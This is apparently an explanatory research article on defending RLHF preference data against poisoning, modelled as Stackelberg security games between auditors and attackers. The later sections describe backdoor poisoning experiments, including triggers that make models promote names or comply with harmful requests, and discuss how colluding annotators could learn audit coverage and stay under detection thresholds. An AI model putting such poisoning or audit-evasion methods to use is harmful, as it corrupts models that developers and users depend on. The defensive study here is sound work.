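# Stackelberg security games and the poisoning of human feedback: auditing preference data for reward models

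## Reward models, poisoned preferences and security games

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers use it because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can tell a good answer from a worse one. Someone can change what the model learns by deliberately supplying false judgements, which researchers call preference poisoning. Checking every judgement would cost about as much as collecting them all, so whoever collects the data has to choose which ones to check, and an attacker may adapt to that choice. Game theorists model this kind of problem as a Stackelberg security game, which they developed mostly for patrols and checkpoints. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the same model to audit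 feedback.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Reward models are trained on preference labels, each of which records which of two answers to a prompt somebody judged better. The label only compares the two answers, so the preferred one may still be wrong.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes several ways of collecting such labels. In an early interface at the AI company Anthropic, a paid worker talked with the model and marked which of two possible replies they preferred. Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so rules out ties, but training used only which reply was preferred, not how strongly. Consumer products also gather labels. ChatGPT has shown users two replies side by side, and other services offer a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. Language models now produce many labels themselves, at much lower cost,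 and the balance between human and machine labels in the latest commercial models is not public.

Large developers often buy human labels from a vendor. Buyer and vendor agree on written instructions, the vendor's workers label pairs of answers, and the data arrives in weekly batches. Lambert's example is a contract of about $500,000 over six weeks, in which the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than the later ones because of quality problems. A preference dataset therefore arrives divided into sources, accounts and batches, which the buyer can accept or reject separately.

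The usual way to turn labels into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y) and sets the chance that a judge prefers y to another answer z at

P(y preferred to z) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The chance depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it.

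A reward model is a model that learns these scores from preference labels. In the common design it is itself a language model, with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and an answer. Training adjusts it to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing, on average over the dataset, the loss

−log σ(r(x, chosen answer) − r(x, rejected answer)).

When a reward model already ranks a pair correctly and with confidence, a reversed label affects a training step much more than a correct one. Suppose the model scores y two points above z. A label in favour of y adds a loss of 0.13, and a label in favour of z adds 2.13. The slope of the loss, which sets how strongly a training step moves the two scores, is 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second, so the reversed label pushes about seven times as hard. This comparison covers only one pair and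 one training step, and correct labels on similar pairs push back. If 100 people judge the same pair and 90 prefer y, the gap in scores that fits best is log(90/10), or about 2.2 points. Reversing 20 of those 90 labels leaves y ranked first but reduces the gap to log(70/30), or about 0.85.

The scores then guide the training of the language model. Machine-learning papers call the language model in this role a policy and write it π. Training looks for the π that makes

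(average score of its answers) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

as large as possible. Here π₀ is the model before this stage, KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's distribution of answers has moved from the old one, and β sets the price of moving. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, write out the exact solution, in which the new probability of an answer is proportional to π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β). It follows that raising one answer's score by an amount d multiplies its odds against every other answer by exp(d/β). With β at 0.1, half a point of undeserved score multiplies the odds by about 150. Real training only approximates this optimum, so the figure is an illustration of how errors in the reward model can grow on their way to the language model, and no forecast.

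Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. It runs the last formula backwards: if the optimal language model follows from the scores, then the scores follow from the language model, as β × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. In the Bradley-Terry formula that extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss in the language model's own probabilities:

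−log σ(β log [π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)]).

Developers can minimize the DPO loss directly on the labels, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Lambert recommends that most practitioners start with DPO. A false label swaps the chosen and rejected answers in the DPO loss, just as it does in the reward-model loss, but with DPO the defender has no reward model to test before the language model changes.

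### False labels and honest disagreement

An attacker who wants to change the trained model can supply false preference labels in two ways. A label flip reverses the label of a pair already in the dataset and leaves the prompt and both answers unchanged. An injection adds new answer pairs with misleading labels. Kusaka and colleagues study flips, and regard a malicious annotator who controls only the label as arguably the most realistic case. That seems right for a vendor's worker who receives prepared pairs, but less obviously right for a product whose users write their own prompts, or for a developer who downloads a dataset that strangers assembled.

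Flipped labels and injected pairs also call for somewhat different checks. To check for a flipped label, the auditor can give the same pair to a second person and compare the answers. The attacker chose or wrote an injected pair, so the auditor has reason to check its source as well as its label.

Sincere labels can also look false. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with three answers and three groups of annotators. The first group ranks the answers A, B, C, the second B, C, A and the third C, A, B. If the groups are equally large, two thirds of the annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No assignment of scores to the answers can reproduce this cycle. On every pair, a third of the labels contradict the majority, although every annotator answered sincerely. An audit that treated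 minority labels as poison would delete a third of this dataset without removing any poisoned labels.

Lambert leaves open whether disagreement between annotators is noise or signal, and lists habits that bias honest labels in the same direction, such as favouring answers that are long, flattering or formatted a certain way. An attacker differs from an honest dissenter in intent, which no dataset records. Disagreement proves little by itself, but it can be a reason to look more closely at an account or a batch.

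### Leaders, followers and targets

A Stackelberg game has two players who move in order. The leader commits to an action, and the follower learns of it and then chooses its own best response. The idea comes from the economics of markets with a few large firms, where one firm may gain by moving first. The leader can also commit to choosing an action at random with fixed probabilities, in which case the follower knows the probabilities but not which action will be drawn.

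In *Playing Games for Security*, Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008) use the following payoffs to show the value of commitment. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both players move at once, the leader does better with a than with b whatever the follower does. The follower can work this out and plays c, so the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to b in advance, the follower does better with d, and the leader gets 3. If the leader instead commits to tossing a fair coin between a and b, the follower still does better with d (which averages 1 for the follower, against 0.5 for c), and the leader averages 3.5. The leader can raise the probability of a to two thirds, for an average of about 3.67. Above that, the follower switches to c and the leader's average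 payoff falls by more than half.

A security game is a Stackelberg game about protecting things. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) dates the first practical use of such games to 2007, when Milind Tambe's group at the University of Southern California began a series of deployments with ARMOR, a program that randomized checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport. IRIS, the group's scheduler for US air marshals, dates from 2009, according to USC Viterbi, the university's engineering school. A system called PROTECT followed for US Coast Guard patrols. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, a similarly named paper at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, presents a training method in which one policy answers and a second improves on the answer, not a defence against false labels.

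When a security game is applied to preference data, the leader is the defender, who collects or buys the data, audits it and trains the reward model, and the follower is the attacker. A target is a unit that the attacker can corrupt and the defender can audit, such as a data source, an annotator account or a batch. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) sets out the formal game, which needs four numbers for each target.

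| If the attacker chooses target i | Defender audits i | Defender does not audit i |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's payoff | D(i, audited) | D(i, missed) |
| Attacker's payoff | A(i, audited) | A(i, missed) |

The game requires only that an audit helps the defender and hurts the attacker, so D(i, audited) is larger than D(i, missed) and A(i, missed) is larger than A(i, audited). The two sides' payoffs need not be opposites. For example, an attack may take effort that matters only to the attacker, or bring publicity that the attacker values more than the defender minds. The basic game also assumes that every audit succeeds, which overstates how reliably people can detect poisoned preference labels.

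The defender's policy is a list of audit probabilities, one per target. If c(i) is the audit probability of target i, an attack on i gives the defender on average

c(i) × D(i, audited) + (1 − c(i)) × D(i, missed),

and the attacker's average has the same form with A in place of D. With a budget of m audits, the probabilities can add up to at most m, and none can exceed 1. Any list that meets these limits corresponds to an actual lottery over sets of audits. Take three targets and a budget of two. A defender who tosses a coin between auditing the first and second targets and auditing the second and third has audit probabilities of 1/2, 1 and 1/2.

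Given the probabilities, the attacker's best response is the target with the highest average payoff for the attacker. Several targets may tie. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the solution most of this literature uses, the defender picks the best commitment against an attacker who always plays a best response and breaks ties in the defender's favor. The example below shows the purpose of this tie-breaking assumption, which sounds naive.

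The defender may not know enough to compute this equilibrium. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that the defender has to know the attacker's payoffs, whereas the attacker needs to know only the audit probabilities, except when breaking ties. Game theorists call a complete set of attacker payoffs an attacker type. A defender who knows nothing about the type can use a maximin policy, which gives the best guaranteed result whatever the attacker wants and depends only on the defender's own payoffs.

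### One guard and two targets

In *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) work through a minimal example in which a defender has one guard and two targets, A and B. The guard can represent a reviewer with time for one audit, and the targets can represent two batches of labels. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds and nothing if the attack is stopped. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A, 1 from a successful attack on B, and 0 from a failed attack.

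If the reviewer always audits the same batch, the attacker corrupts the other one, and the defender loses 1 each time. Alternating between the batches on a timetable that the attacker knows is no better, because the attacker corrupts whichever batch is not being audited each time.

Now let the reviewer choose by lottery, with probability c for A and 1 − c for B. An attack on A succeeds when the reviewer is at B, so it is worth 3 × (1 − c) to the attacker. An attack on B succeeds when the reviewer is at A, so it is worth 1 × c. The indifference rule is to raise the protection of the more attractive target until the attacker has no reason to prefer it:

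3 × (1 − c) = c, which gives c = 3/4.

The reviewer therefore audits A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4, and the attacker's expected payoff is 3/4 on either target. Under the tie-breaking assumption, the attacker chooses A, where the reviewer is absent a quarter of the time, so the defender's expected payoff is −1/4.

No other lottery does better. If c is below 3/4, the attacker strictly prefers A and succeeds there more than a quarter of the time. If c is above 3/4, the attacker moves to B, whose audit probability is now below 1/4, and the defender loses more than 3/4. Leaving the reviewer idle some of the time only helps the attacker. Gan and colleagues warn that the indifference rule does not find the equilibrium in every game, so in general the defender needs an algorithm.

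| Audit probabilities (A, B) | Attacker's best response | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff | Defender's payoff at the worse target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | B | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0, 1 | A | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| 1/2, 1/2 | A | 3/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| 3/4, 1/4 | A or B, tie | 3/4 | −1/4 (if A) | −3/4 |

Randomizing works because the attacker has to choose a target before knowing which one the reviewer will check. The lottery puts both targets at risk of review, when a fixed choice would always leave one safe to attack. The defender can also weight the lottery so that the target the attacker wants most is the riskier one to attack.

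The tie matters because the defender's expected loss would be 0.75 instead of 0.25 if the attacker chose B over A. The standard answer is that the defender can remove the tie with very little extra loss. With audit probabilities of 0.74 for A and 0.26 for B, A is worth 0.78 to the attacker and B only 0.74, so the attacker strictly prefers A, and the defender's expected loss rises only to 0.26. Favourable tie-breaking is therefore a convenient assumption that makes the optimum well defined.

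This answer holds for an attacker who calculates exactly. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove that in finite Stackelberg games with randomly drawn payoffs, the leader's best commitment is, with probability one, either a fixed choice or a lottery to which the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. The theorem does not apply directly to security games, which have more structure, but the two-batch example has the same weakness. At 0.74 and 0.26, an attacker who carelessly picks B gives up 0.04, while the defender's expected loss rises from 0.26 to 0.74.

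The even split in the table is the maximin policy, which earns the defender −1/2 against every attacker type. The equilibrium policy earns −1/4 against this attacker, a quarter of a point more, but it doesn't guarantee −1/2 against other types. Suppose the defender has the type backwards, and the attacker in fact gains 3 from B and 1 from A. Against audit probabilities of 3/4 for A and 1/4 for B, this attacker corrupts B and succeeds three times out of four, so the defender earns −3/4, a quarter of a point less than with the even split.

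## Who moves first and what each side sees

In a security game, the defender moves first, but false preference labels arrive before anyone audits them. Whether the game fits therefore depends on what the defender can commit to in advance and what the attacker can find out about that commitment.

### The proposal to audit feedback as a security game

Kim and colleagues describe an attacker who selects which preference data to corrupt, aiming to move the trained model as far as possible from a written standard of behaviour. The defender has a limited auditing budget and commits to a policy before the attacker chooses. The defender might discard or relabel suspicious samples, compare annotators with one another, or concentrate on the data points that most influence the model. Weaker language models could do some of the checking cheaply, though they may miss subtle corruption. Kim and colleagues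 object that existing filters treat poisoning as a fixed classification task, which may encourage attackers to craft data that falls just below a filter's threshold.

The proposal is less than a page long and includes no algorithm or experiment. It assumes that the attacker knows the audit policy. Kim and colleagues admit that full knowledge is unrealistic, but argue that contributors can partly learn which samples or annotators tend to be audited. They call the assumption a "conservative design principle" because a policy that holds up when some of it leaks will probably also hold up in milder conditions. They don't prove this claim, which is true in the simplest security games but can fail in games that more closely resemble poisoning.

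They also concede several difficulties. To fill in the payoffs, the defender needs to know how much harm particular false labels cause, despite noise, colluding annotators and data that drifts over time. The defender also has to run random audits that contributors can partly observe. Finally, the game assumes a very strong attacker, so what a policy guarantees against a weaker one remains an open question.

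### An attacker who moves first

Research on data poisoning often puts the attacker in the lead. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, write the attacker's problem as

choose P to maximize L(V, w*), where w* is the w that minimizes L(T ∪ P, w).

Here T is the clean training data, P the poison, V a separate validation set, w the model's parameters and L the loss. The attacker picks the data, and the learner responds by training on it without inspecting any of it.

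Lu and colleagues think either side could realistically move first, depending on whether the defender is aware of the threat. They tested both orders on classifiers of handwritten digits, with poison equal to 3% of the training set. A small convolutional network lost 1.11 percentage points of accuracy when the attacker led and 0.47 when the defender led. In the same order, the losses were 1.50 and 1.06 points for a plain three-layer network, and 2.79 and 2.56 for logistic regression. Moving first helped the defender each time, but the defender's only move was to set the model's parameters, so the results don't measure how much an audit policy would help.

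The two formulations describe different parts of one sequence. In a longer version of their paper, Kim and colleagues themselves remark that the attacker "must act first", which gives the defender a chance to audit. With the policy and the audit as separate moves, the order is:

1. The defender fixes the audit policy, including the budget, the audit probabilities and what happens to data that fails.
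2. The attacker submits false labels, knowing whatever has leaked about the policy.
3. The defender draws the targets to audit, removes or corrects the false labels that the audits find, and trains the reward model on the rest.

The defender leads between steps 1 and 2, as in a security game, and the attacker leads between steps 2 and 3, as in the formulation of Lu and colleagues. The defender can solve the sequence backwards, first working out what training does with each set of false labels to get the payoffs for a missed attack. Those payoffs determine which target the attacker prefers under each policy, and the defender picks the policy with that response in mind.

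The random draw belongs in step 3. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) describes the usual assumption that attackers know the probabilities but have to plan before the defender makes the draw. Guards in the field can't always ensure this. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015) studies attackers who watch in real time and see whether some targets are protected at that moment. A data auditor can avoid this problem by making the draw after a batch has closed. Submitted labels are fixed, so knowing the result no longer helps the attacker choose a target.

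A developer who downloads a finished preference dataset cannot move first, because the false labels are already there and no policy announced now can change them. The defender-leader model fits this case only if the attacker, while making the labels, expected later users to audit at rates that were common knowledge. Otherwise the developer's problem is to search where false labels are most likely and would do the most harm.

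### Why the policy has to stay fixed

In the earlier example, the defender has one reviewer and two batches, and commits to auditing A with probability 0.74 and B with probability 0.26. The attacker prefers to corrupt A, and the defender's expected loss is 0.26. After the labels arrive, the defender can infer that the attacker chose A and would do better to audit A with certainty. But an attacker who expects this switch corrupts B instead, a defender who anticipates that choice audits B, and so on.

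Without a binding commitment, the two sides in effect choose at the same time. In equilibrium, the defender still audits A three times out of four, but the attacker now corrupts A half the time and B half the time. The defender loses 0.25 on average when the attacker picks A and 0.75 when the attacker picks B, so the expected loss is 0.5, nearly double the loss with a binding commitment.

A leader who is free to revise its choice also does worse in the earlier game with actions a and b. Once the follower has chosen d, the leader would gain by switching away from b, so a follower who foresees this plays c instead.

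Audits have the same weakness. An audit costs money, and once the labels have arrived, it can't deter anyone from submitting them. If the data look clean, a manager may skip the check, and contributors who expect that have little to fear. Sometimes the defender has to promise not to check. Korzhyk and colleagues mention that air marshals could in principle fly some legs of a tour as ordinary passengers, but attackers would have to believe that a marshal on board would not intervene in a hijacking.

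The policy can still respond to the data if the defender fixes the response rule in advance. For example, the defender might commit to auditing, with probability 0.9, any account that often disagrees with second opinions. The attacker can plan around this rule just as it can around a fixed probability, so the defender should treat the rule as part of the policy when choosing the commitment.

Kim and colleagues don't discuss how to make an audit policy credible, but ordinary procurement and cryptographic tools seem suitable. If the defender buys reviewers' hours in advance and can't get a refund, skipping audits saves no money. A contract with a labelling vendor can set the minimum share of each batch that the defender will audit and give the defender the right to refuse a batch. The defender then can't change these terms alone.

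The random draws need a record as well. Before a batch closes, the defender can publish a cryptographic hash of a secret random number, then reveal the number after the audit so that anyone who knows the policy can recompute which targets were drawn. If the draw also depends on a public random value released only after the batch closes, the defender can't choose a number that selects the targets it prefers, and an insider can't leak the draw early. This record proves that the draw followed the policy, but not that the reviewer read the labels carefully.

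### What contributors can find out

Annotators may never see an audit, but they do see a rejected batch, a withheld payment or a closed account. Each of these suggests that somebody checked the labels and found a problem. Acceptance is less informative, because accepted labels may have been correct and passed an audit, been false and missed by the auditor, or never been audited. From outcomes alone, an attacker can estimate only a target's effective coverage, which is the probability of an audit multiplied by the chance that the audit finds the false labels, but that estimate is enough to choose a target.

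Measuring effective coverage takes time and risks the account. Suppose coverage is 25% and an annotator puts false labels into six weekly batches. The chance that all six are accepted is 0.75^6, or about 18%, so a clean record is weak evidence that nobody is checking. Fifty colluding accounts under the same policy would collect 300 outcomes in those six weeks if they all kept working, enough to estimate coverage to within about five percentage points. Collusion therefore matters even before anyone coordinates an attack, because pooling outcomes reduces the time and risk each account needs to take on to learn the coverage.

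The defender can slow this learning by holding back rejections until the contract ends, or by closing accounts in groups so that no single batch explains a ban. However, holding back rejections deprives honest annotators of feedback on how to apply the instructions, and delaying closures lets accounts the defender has already caught keep producing labels. Unlike paid annotators, users who click a thumbs-up in a consumer product receive no payment or rejection notice, and can learn about the audit only from how the product later behaves, if at all.

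### Simultaneous play

If the attacker can't see the policy, neither side can respond to the other's choice, and the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. *The Mysteries of Security Games* warns that the Stackelberg solution is appropriate only when the attacker observes the defender, and that many attackers do little surveillance. A defender who doesn't know how much contributors see therefore seems to need two policies and a way to choose between them.

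Korzhyk and colleagues prove that in a large class of security games, the defender can use the same strategy whether or not the attacker observes it. If the attacker strikes a single target, and any resource that can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group, then every optimal commitment is also a Nash equilibrium strategy for the defender. The defender also can't pick the wrong equilibrium, because any equilibrium strategy of one side forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other.

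The proof uses the fact that more coverage of a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. In simultaneous play, the defender's equilibrium policies are exactly those that minimize the attacker's best available payoff. If an optimal commitment left the attacker with more than this minimum, the defender could slightly raise the coverage of all the attacker's favourite targets, keep them the favourites, and do better on every one of them. This would contradict the assumption that the commitment was optimal. The second condition ensures that the defender can make this adjustment without changing the coverage of other targets in the same group.

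An audit that covers one batch or one account at a time automatically meets the second condition. Korzhyk and colleagues also consider a defender who thinks the attacker will see the policy with some probability. If the optimal commitment is also a Nash strategy, it remains an equilibrium choice whatever that probability is, so the defender doesn't need to estimate the probability. For these games, the theorem supports the conservative principle of Kim and colleagues.

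The policy is the same whether or not the attacker observes it, but the defender's payoff may differ. In the two-batch example, the reviewer audits A with probability 3/4 in both cases, but the expected loss is 0.25 with a visible commitment and 0.5 in simultaneous play. The theorem also applies to an attacker who can't observe the policy only if that attacker plays an equilibrium strategy, so it does not cover one who simply guesses.

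When the defender can cover targets only in fixed groups, the optimal commitment may not be a Nash strategy. In one of Korzhyk and colleagues' examples, the defender can cover only targets 1 and 2 together or targets 3 and 4 together. Attacks on target 1 do the defender no harm, attacks on target 2 do, and the attacker has no interest in 3 or 4. The best commitment covers each pair half the time, because any more coverage of the first pair would make the attacker switch from target 1 to target 2. In simultaneous play the defender can't influence the attacker's choice this way, so the only equilibrium policy covers the first pair all the time, and the attacker strikes target 2. A buyer who can audit accounts only in fixed bundles could face the same problem, though it seems to be uncommon. In random games with ten targets and a single attack, the optimal commitment failed to be a Nash strategy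 in fewer than 6% of cases.

### Several targets at once

The condition of a single attack is harder to meet. Kim and colleagues use the standard game, in which the attacker picks one target, but someone who controls several annotator accounts can corrupt several at once. Korzhyk and colleagues show that the theorem can then fail even if every audit covers one target. One of their examples has a defender with one audit, an attacker with two attacks, and these payoffs:

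| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender, audited / missed | −10 / −11 | 0 / −3 | 0 / −3 |
| Attacker, audited / missed | 1 / 3 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 2 |

An attack on target 1 does severe damage to the defender, and an audit there recovers only one point of it. In preference data, target 1 could be an influential source whose false labels reviewers rarely find. If the attacker can see the policy, the defender does best by committing to audit target 1 with probability 2/3 and each of the others with probability 1/6. All three targets are then equally attractive to the attacker, who strikes 2 and 3 if ties are broken in the defender's favour. The defender can secure this response by moving a little more probability to target 1.

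If the attacker can't see the policy, auditing target 1 doesn't deter an attack. An audit is more useful at target 2 or 3, where it saves the defender three points if that target is attacked. In the only equilibrium, the defender never audits target 1, and the attacker always attacks it and one of the others, chosen at random. The defender's expected payoffs are as follows.

| Audit probabilities (1, 2, 3) | Attacker sees the policy | Attacker plays the simultaneous equilibrium |
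|---|---|---|
| 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | −5 | −12.8 |
| 0, 1/2, 1/2 | −12.5 | −12.5 |

So the policy designed for an observant attacker isn't the best one against an attacker who sees nothing, contrary to a strict reading of the conservative principle. In this one constructed game, the defender loses only about 0.3 by using that policy against a blind attacker, but loses 7.5 by planning for a blind attacker when the attacker is watching. Korzhyk and colleagues also drew 1,000 random games for each of many settings, and with two or three attacks the optimal commitment failed to be a Nash strategy in a relatively large number of them. They leave open what a defender should do in such games when it's unclear what the attacker can see.

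### Attackers who see only part of the policy

Most contributors probably know something about the audits without knowing the probabilities. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, model this with a finding from psychology: people with little evidence lean towards assuming that all possibilities are equally likely, and they give up that assumption slowly. If the defender takes one of n possible actions with probability x, the attacker perceives

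x′ = α × (1/n) + (1 − α) × x,

where α runs from 0 for an attacker who perceives the policy correctly to 1 for one who has learned nothing.

In the two-batch example, an attacker with α = 1/4 stays with batch A as long as it perceives A's audit probability to be at most 3/4. If the defender has judged the attacker correctly, it can therefore raise the true probability to 5/6, which reduces the expected loss by 0.08, from 0.25 to about 0.17. But if the attacker in fact sees the policy clearly, it moves to B and the expected loss rises to 0.83, which is 0.58 more than if the defender had not tried to exploit the attacker's ignorance.

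Pita and colleagues tested their approach on 218 people, who played 2,960 games in which they tried to steal treasure from behind one of eight doors guarded by three pirates. The experiment varied the payoffs and how much of the guards' policy the players could observe. A policy that allowed for both this bias and imprecise choices earned the defender significantly more than the standard Stackelberg policy, which in some cases also did worse than simple baseline policies. The experiment supports allowing for misperception in general, but it can't supply a value of α for annotators, because the players weren't trying to corrupt a model or risking the loss of their accounts.

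An attacker may also stop surveillance because of its cost. *Security Games with Surveillance Cost and Optimal Timing of Attack Execution* (An, Brown and colleagues, 2013) models an attacker who incurs a fixed cost for each observation, updates a belief about the defender's policy, and decides each time whether to attack or keep watching. It proves that the attacker stops after a limited number of observations, because each one changes the belief less while the cost stays the same. For an annotator, the cost could be the risk of losing the account while testing the audit.

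In simulations with five targets and one guard, a policy that took this decision into account earned the defender more than the standard Stackelberg policy at every observation cost tried. The two policies converged as that cost fell. The new policy still did better when the defender somewhat overestimated the cost, which is the dangerous mistake because it makes the attacker seem less informed than they are. However, the defender in this model has to know what the attacker believed before watching, and it's hard to see how a buyer of preference data would find that out. The simulations also left out attackers who could watch at almost no cost, as a large group of colluding accounts might.

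### Announcing, disclosing in part, or hiding

Korzhyk and colleagues note that a leader who commits optimally does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the same game, if ties are broken in the leader's favour. A defender who knows the payoffs and can stick to an announced policy therefore has good reason to announce it. The case for announcing is strongest when contributors work for months or share what they learn, since they would discover much of the policy anyway. It is also strong when audits deter attacks on a source better than they repair the damage, as with target 1 above, because auditing such a source is nearly useless if nobody knows about it.

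Keeping the audit policy secret can be better than announcing it when attackers would guess wrong in a way that helps the defender and have few chances to correct the guess. Anonymous users of a consumer product may be such attackers. A defender who can't keep to the policy also gains little by announcing it, because contributors will eventually notice that the audits don't match it.

Partial disclosure seems best for a vendor contract. The defender can publish the audit rates and the consequences of failing, but keep the draw secret until the batch has closed and never disclose how the checks work. Audit rates can deter attackers only if they are known. Detection methods usually work better when kept secret, because attackers who know a threshold can shape their labels to stay under it.

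Fully disclosing the rates is riskier when the defender is unsure what the attacker wants, because an attacker with unexpected aims can see exactly where the protection is weak. A defender who is that unsure can announce the maximin policy instead, which is the even split in the two-batch example.

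## How much damage false preferences do and how many are needed

To do better than the maximin policy, a defender has to estimate payoffs: what the attacker gains when false labels go undetected, what those labels cost to supply, and what the defender loses. Most of the evidence on damage comes from experiments in which researchers falsify a known share of a dataset, train a model on it and observe the results. The evidence on cost comes mostly from mathematical work on the smallest number of false labels that could succeed in a simplified model of training.

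### Backdoors in 22 language models

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) poisoned the preference data of 22 language models in eight scenarios. Each attack planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular phrase, the trigger. In four scenarios, the attacker altered 3% of the pairs in Anthropic's public dataset HH-RLHF so that the trigger would make the model mention a chosen brand, politician or political topic. In the other four, the attacker altered 5% of the public dataset UltraFeedback so that the trigger would make answers less helpful, truthful or honest, or worse at following instructions. The main experiments used DPO.

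Fu and colleagues scored attacks on what a model mentions by measuring how much more often, in percentage points, the chosen name appeared in the poisoned model's answers to triggered prompts than in the answers of a model trained on clean data. They multiplied this difference by a measure of how normally the poisoned model behaved without the trigger. The average score ranged from 0.67 out of 100 for Yi-1.5-9B to 81.34 for Qwen-1.5-14B, although the attacker had altered the same share of the same dataset for both. Across five model families, larger models were not reliably safer.

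| Model family | Score, with the model's size in billions of parameters |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 7.8 (0.5), 28.8 (1.5), 15.6 (3), 30.8 (7), 78.2 (14), 54.0 (32) |
| Llama-2 | 65.5 (7), 11.1 (13) |
| OLMo | 9.7 (1), 15.0 (7) |
| Gemma-2 | 10.5 (2), 8.8 (9) |
| Yi-1.5 | 2.3 (6), 0.7 (9) |

Success also varied with the attacker's goal, even on the same model. Llama-3.1-8B mentioned Donald Trump 47 percentage points more often after the trigger, but immigration less than one point more often. A defender therefore has to measure the attacker's gain on the model and for the kinds of harm that matter, rather than rely on a published average. Ordinary testing would reveal little of this damage, because without the trigger most of the models mentioned the name at a rate within two percentage points of a clean model's. Some of the backdoors also responded to triggers that weren't in the poisoned data.

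Fu and colleagues found a log-linear relationship between the share of poisoned data and the size of the effect. This usually means that each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the effect by roughly the same factor, at least until the effect nears its ceiling. If so, a defender who has measured the damage at 5% can't estimate the damage at 1% by dividing by five. Running the experiment at several shares would be safer.

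### When the attacker also reaches the fine-tuning data

Before developers use preference labels, they usually train the language model to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned both stages for four models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. The attacker wanted the model to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger appeared. They read the final model's answers to a separate set of harmful questions and counted how often it complied.

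The fine-tuning data contained 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Corrupting 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, made the model comply with more than 90% of the triggered requests. Training on clean preference labels then reduced this to almost nothing, both with DPO and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that trains the language model on the reward model's scores. If the attacker had also falsified some preference labels, the harmful behaviour could return. The smallest model gave these results with DPO:

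| Share of refusal examples corrupted | Share of preference labels flipped | Compliance with triggered requests |
|---|---|---|
| up to 4% | 0 | 0% |
| 0 | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0 | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues compare the second and fourth rows as two ways to allocate a total budget of 1.5%. But the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes, so adding them doesn't give the number of false examples. The fourth row includes only about 22 corrupted refusals.

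With PPO, the two kinds of poison depended on each other even more. Flipping 5% of the preference labels alone had almost no effect, and the same was true of corrupting 2% of the refusals alone. Together they largely succeeded on the larger models but not on the smallest one.

The standard security game fits the PPO experiment poorly because it gives each target a payoff that doesn't depend on what happens at other targets. In the experiment, the same flipped labels did either negligible or severe harm depending on 90 examples in a different dataset. A defender who runs a test that poisons only the preference data may therefore greatly underestimate the loss from a missed attack. Such a test would also miss one benefit of clean preference labels, which suppressed a backdoor planted earlier.

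The attacks in both *PoisonBench* and the experiments of Sanderson and colleagues require some control over prompts, because the trigger has to appear in them. A vendor's worker who only labels prepared pairs doesn't have that control.

Some training uses no preference labels, so false ones can't affect it. Sanderson and colleagues give the example of group relative policy optimization (GRPO) with a fixed scoring rule. The language model writes several answers to a prompt, the rule scores them, and training favours the answers that score better than the rest of the group. The rule might check a calculation against the known answer or run tests on code. The protection comes from the rule, because GRPO can also take its scores from a reward model trained on preference labels. Developers can't write such a rule for making a model tactful or well organized, so training for these qualities remains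 exposed to false labels. Even with a rule, an attacker could poison the training if untrusted computers generated the answers.

### From the reward model to the language model

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) followed injected pairs through each stage of training. Their attacker used no trigger and wanted the language model to mention one of six names, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer, either favourably or unfavourably. They injected 3,500 pairs into a dataset of 349,000 (about 1%) and 2,000 pairs into a dataset of 44,000 (about 5%), and added some of the same poisoned data to the fine-tuning data. They ran 24 attacks, one for each combination of dataset, name and attitude.

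The poisoned and clean reward models both ranked ordinary pairs correctly about 72% of the time. They differed on pairs where at least one answer mentioned the chosen name. For example, when an answer the attacker wanted was paired with the one people had originally preferred, the poisoned models scored the attacker's answer higher 88% of the time on the smaller dataset and 90% on the larger, compared with 22% and 65% for the clean models.

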